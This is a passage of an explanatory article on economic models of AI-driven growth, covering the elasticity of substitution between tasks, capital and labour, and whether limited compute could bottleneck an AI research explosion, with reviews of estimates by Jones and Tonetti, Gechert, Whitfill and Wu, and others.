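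To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research uses part of the economy's output, so automating production also automates research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines lead firms to automate more tasks. In one version of the model, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, every machine improves as fast as machines in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls this second version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rapid and regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

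Each version has three possible long-run outcomes:

- **Full automation.** Machines eventually take over every task. Capital's share of income rises to 100% and output becomes infinite at a finite date.
- **Incomplete automation.** People always perform 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.
- **The baseline.** The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income stays roughly constant.

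If AI continues past patterns, the paths to the different outcomes are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In Jones's May 2026 slides, which have newer figures than the March paper, growth rises over several decades from 2.0% a year to only 3.0%. The March paper puts income per person in 2060 just 13% above what it would be with constant growth.

Growth is much faster in "Moore's Law Everywhere". In the May slides, it starts at 4.7% a year and later reaches 13%. According to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about the model by Bayesian Investor, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in a version of the paper that sets σ at 0.2. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

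The two versions differ because of a single measure of feedback, Φ, which works like γ. In the March paper, Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. The baseline ends in an explosion if Φ is above one, but if Φ is below one, growth settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times the population growth rate. With a population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19% a year in the very long run. Even the cautious version ends with extremely fast growth by historical standards, although it takes more than a century to get close. The 19% figure is also sensitive to small changes in Φ, since it would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 49% if Φ were 0.98.

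### Why GATE and Jones and Tonetti disagree

GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model both treat tasks as complements. GATE produces growth above 20% a year with less than a third of labour tasks automated, while Jones and Tonetti's model produces about 3% with more than four fifths of all tasks automated. These shares are not comparable, because GATE's includes only tasks that AI takes over from today's workers, while Jones and Tonetti's also includes everything that machines have taken over since long before AI. Growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do.

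The elasticities also differ, at 0.61 in GATE and 0.2 or 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's versions. We can separate the two influences by assuming that machines are so plentiful that human tasks are the only bottleneck, and that workers move freely to the tasks that remain. The combined output of all tasks then grows each year as follows.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
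|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 4% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 14% | 16% | 31% |
| 20% | 32% | 38% | 76% |

The automation rates in the first two rows are close to the historical rates for private business and for computers. At those rates, growth stays far below 30% a year even with GATE's higher elasticity. With 20% of the remaining tasks automated each year, growth exceeds 30% even when σ is 0.2. The speed of automation accounts for most of the gap between the forecasts, though the elasticity also matters.

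An economy can match these figures only if AI labour also grows quickly. Otherwise the automated tasks become bottlenecks themselves. In GATE, automation and AI labour grow together because a larger stock of effective compute both widens the range of tasks AI can do and adds digital workers. Going from 30% to 60% automation in five years, for example, means automating almost 11% of the remaining tasks each year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas improve machines and lead to more automation, but the historical record determines how strong that effect is.

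The main disagreement is therefore whether the historical record is a good guide to AI. Bayesian Investor thinks it is not, because AI systems can now carry what they learn from one task to another, and because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The post predicts that robots will match typical workers at general labour around 2030 and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. The elasticity between human and automated tasks would then hardly matter, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy. This forecast assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

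Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since driverless vehicles completed a desert race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005.

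## What measurements say about the elasticity

All four models need a value for σ, but none estimates it directly. Economists have estimated σ between capital and labour since the 1960s, and most of the evidence puts it below one. For AI research, where the inputs are researchers' work and computing power, the first estimate dates from 2025 and gives two opposite answers.

### Why a good Cobb–Douglas fit proves little

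Cobb–Douglas functions often fit data on output, capital and labour closely, as in 1928, and the exponents often come out near the income shares. These results don't establish that σ is one, because bookkeeping alone can produce them.

In national accounts, the value of output equals the incomes of workers and owners of capital:

Y = w·L + r·K

This is true by definition, whatever the technology. Suppose that labour always receives 75% of income. Output growth is then 0.75 times the growth of the wage bill plus 0.25 times the growth of capital's income, and the identity becomes

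Y = A·K^0.25·L^0.75

where A is a constant times w^0.75·r^0.25. If employment grows by 1% a year, capital by 3% and wages by 2%, with r constant, output grows by 3%. A Cobb–Douglas function attributes 1.5 points of this to the inputs and 1.5 points to productivity, but the "productivity" is only 0.75 times the growth in wages. The function fits perfectly, and would do so for any σ that happened to go with stable shares.

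Henry Phelps Brown made this argument in 1957, and Herbert Simon and Ferdinand Levy made it again in 1963. *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra* (Shaikh, 1974) is the best-known demonstration. Shaikh invented data that spelled HUMBUG on a graph of output per worker against capital per worker, and gave them a stable profit share. He then applied the method Robert Solow had used on American data in 1957, in which income shares are used to separate productivity from the effect of capital. The invented data fitted a Cobb–Douglas function very well.

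Solow (1974) replied in *Law of Production and Laws of Algebra* that the 1957 method was never a test of the production function, because it assumed that inputs earn their marginal products. A proper test would fit the function without income shares and then compare the exponents with the shares. When Solow did this with the humbug data, allowing for a steady productivity trend, the good fit disappeared. Shaikh later answered that a more flexible trend would restore the good fit.

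The dispute was still going in 2010, when the economist Jonathan Temple argued that the critique works only "part-time", under special assumptions such as constant income shares. Felipe and McCombie (2012), in *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique*, maintained that it applies to any production function estimated from money values, including the CES function. A sufficiently flexible formula can fit the identity even when shares change. Data in physical units, such as bushels of wheat and tonnes of fertiliser, avoid the problem.

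Even if Temple is right, the critique is strongest when factor shares are stable, and stable shares are also what made Cobb–Douglas look so successful in the twentieth century. Evidence about σ therefore has to come from something other than how closely the function fits the data.

### Estimates for capital and labour

Many studies measure how much more capital per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the price of capital. Technology changes at the same time, which makes the results hard to interpret.

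Suppose σ is 0.5, capital per worker doubles, and new methods let each worker do the work of two. Capital per unit of effective labour is unchanged, so the return on capital stays the same while wages double. An economist who overlooked the new methods would see that capital per worker and the ratio of wages to the return on capital had both doubled, and would conclude that σ is one. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in 1978 that data on output, inputs and prices over time cannot separate σ from this kind of technical change without further assumptions.

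Young (2025), whose work Jones and Tonetti summarise, estimates a nested CES function, which combines capital, labour and intermediate goods in layers, and finds σ between capital and labour of about 0.4–0.5. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, use differences in local wages to estimate σ for individual American factories. They then add the effect of customers switching between factories that use more or less capital, and get 0.5–0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

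Some estimates of σ are above one. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) compared trends across countries and found that labour's share fell more where investment goods became cheaper faster, which implies a σ of about 1.25.

Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1, but they thought publication bias had made it far too high. Researchers seldom publish negative elasticities, which theory rules out, and statistically significant results are easier to publish. A study with noisy data reaches significance only if its estimate is large, so the published record contains too many large values. Less precise studies report higher elasticities, which is a sign of this bias.

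They put the mean at 0.3 after correcting for this publication bias and for two features of method: comparing countries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman did, and omitting the condition that links the use of capital to its return. Publication bias accounts for at least half of the reduction, so correcting for it alone would lower the average to 0.6 or less. The rest of the reduction depends on which methods one trusts.

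Most of these estimates reject Cobb–Douglas, but they vary widely. With equal weights on capital and labour and a fixed workforce, unlimited capital could raise output by only 35% if σ is 0.3, but fivefold if σ is 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti offer simpler evidence. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ is below one, an input's share should fall as the input becomes abundant. The rise in the 1990s doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because firms were then finding new uses for computers faster than prices were falling. The figures also predate most of the boom in spending on AI data centres.

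### Tasks are harder to substitute than capital and labour

The growth models depend on σ between tasks, which is probably lower than σ between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms do slightly more of the tasks that machines already perform and slightly less of the others. They also give machines some tasks that people used to do. The task elasticity measures only the first response, while the capital–labour elasticity measures both.

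If machines are about equally productive at all the tasks they perform, and likewise people, capital per worker is proportional to

(f/(1−f))·(w/r)^σ

where σ is the task elasticity. Suppose it is 0.2, machines perform half of all tasks and relative wages rise by 10%. With f fixed, capital per worker rises by only 1.9%. If firms also automate a little more, so that f goes from 50% to 50.7%, capital per worker rises by 4.8%. An economist looking only at total capital and labour would then estimate an elasticity of about 0.5.

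Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper bound on the task elasticity, and use this bound to justify their value of 0.3. The more work firms reassigned in the data, the further the task elasticity lies below the estimate. It should be close to estimates from short periods, when firms have little time to reorganise, and further below those from long periods.

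Reassigning tasks would also explain an odd result in Young's work, which Jones and Tonetti confirm with their own data. In an ordinary CES function fitted to American private business since 1950, capital appears to become 1.0% less productive each year, even though machines have improved. In the task model, this happens because automation spreads the same capital over more tasks, so each task gets less.

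### Could the long-run function still be Cobb–Douglas?

A low measured σ does not necessarily rule out a σ of one in the long run. In *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005), Charles Jones showed how they could both be true. The technique a firm uses at any moment allows little substitution, but the firm can switch to another technique over time.

In the simplest version, each technique uses capital and labour in fixed proportions, so its own σ is zero. It produces the smaller of b·K and a·L, where b and a are the productivities of capital and labour. Inventors discover N techniques, and the values of b and a follow independent Pareto distributions, so the number of techniques that reach a given b falls by a constant factor each time b doubles, and likewise for a.

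To produce an amount y, a technique needs b of at least y/K and a of at least y/L. The number of techniques that manage this is proportional to

N·(K/y)^p·(L/y)^q

where p and q measure how quickly good techniques become rare. The best technique is roughly where this number falls to one. Solving for y gives output proportional to

N^(1/(p+q))·K^(p/(p+q))·L^(q/(p+q))

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, although no single technique allows any substitution. If p is 1 and q is 2, the exponents are one third on capital and two thirds on labour.

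Jones's result depends on the Pareto distributions, and other distributions would generally give a different σ. It also assumes that inventors have already found suitable techniques. An economy whose capital grows a thousandfold in a few years may need ways of working that nobody has yet had a reason to invent. The argument is a good reason not to treat a short-run estimate as permanent, but it does not show how quickly σ could rise from 0.3 or 0.5 towards one.

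### Researchers and computing power

AI research needs cognitive labour, from people or AI systems, and compute for experiments. If the two are complements, a fixed supply of chips could limit progress even with an enormous number of AI researchers. This matters most for a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating rate without more chips.

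Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model software progress as

Ȧ = A^φ·F(C, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, C is research compute and L is cognitive labour. F is a CES function, φ is again the effect of existing ideas on research, and λ is at most one because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

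If σ is above one, progress keeps accelerating when φ + λ exceeds one. If σ is exactly one, φ plus λ times labour's share must exceed one. If σ is below one, φ alone must exceed one. With φ at 0.4, λ at 0.8 and equal weights on the inputs, the three values are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so progress keeps accelerating only in the first case. A φ above one would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

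To estimate σ, they collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first equation is

ln(C/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

where H is the number of staff, w their wage and r the rental price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs used far more of it per person. The estimate is σ = 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

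But labs may need more compute simply because their largest models, known as frontier models, keep growing. An experiment at close to full size costs far more than it did ten years ago, even though each calculation costs less. The second version of the model therefore replaces compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can afford, which is research compute divided by training compute, T. The equation becomes

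ln(C/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln T

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. A 95% confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the data extends up to about 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

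| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but with different compute prices the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is statistically compatible with the Cobb–Douglas value of one.

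Adding training compute to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if the first version is correct. This supports the second version, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no separate series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments is then constant by assumption, so the regression can detect only whether labs with a given amount of training compute changed their headcount when prices changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

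The data also end before AI agents did much research, and the model treats all labour as equally skilled. More capable AI researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

Better software could also ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If it raised the effective amounts of compute and labour by the same proportion, their ratio would stay constant and the condition for acceleration would be φ + λ > 1 for any value of σ. But if labs use the gains to train larger frontier models, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second version, the number of frontier-sized experiments does not rise.

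More recent models of AI research have not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, experimental compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ below one between research tasks and leaves experimental compute for future work. Its σ concerns how far AI labour can replace human labour, while Whitfill and Wu's concerns how far labour of either kind can replace compute, so one could be high and the other low.

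### Extrapolating to vast amounts of AI labour

Tom Davidson, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), objects to using such estimates for an intelligence explosion at all. Economists measure σ from fairly small changes in the ratio of inputs, but AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. A CES function that fits the small changes may not fit the large ones.

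The table illustrates the problem by showing total research effort when compute is fixed, the two inputs have equal weights and labour grows from a starting level of 1.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 17 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | 512 | no ceiling |

When labour doubles, σ values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give almost the same result, and no existing data could distinguish them. But they imply very different limits on how much extra labour could multiply research effort with today's chips: 16-fold, 512-fold and no limit. If σ were 0.5, any number of researchers, thinking at any speed, could at most double research effort, which is hard to believe. Davidson thinks a lab with so much labour would change how it does research, for example by relying more on small experiments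 and planning each one more carefully.

The best reply to Davidson's objection is that σ could just as well fall. Labs would presumably make the easiest substitutions first, such as cancelling badly designed experiments. After that, further progress might depend on tests that need a certain amount of compute however clever the researchers are. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for a low ceiling but doesn't show that the ceiling is high. By the same reasoning, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 is no safer to extrapolate than their estimate near zero.

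### What AI labs now measure

AI labs have begun to publish data on how much research their systems can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers its own coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

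Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code to run and serve models.

These figures are indirect evidence about the automated share, f. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed between March and October. The figures also do not show what σ is. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks as three separate determinants of progress. Completion rates are mainly evidence about the share of tasks.

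One of OpenAI's survey questions comes closer to measuring the elasticity. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep their coding agents. If those two losses would do equal harm, they show how much compute matters relative to staff. They imply a weight on compute of about 0.59 in a Cobb–Douglas function and about 0.61 in a CES function with σ at 0.5. Both functions fit the answers exactly, so the answers cannot distinguish between them. Telling them apart would take further questions about larger or smaller losses, and the replies would still be guesses about a hypothetical choice.

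Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate σ with randomised trials. For example, a lab could give similar teams different amounts of compute and measure how much extra labour the teams with less compute need to make the same progress.
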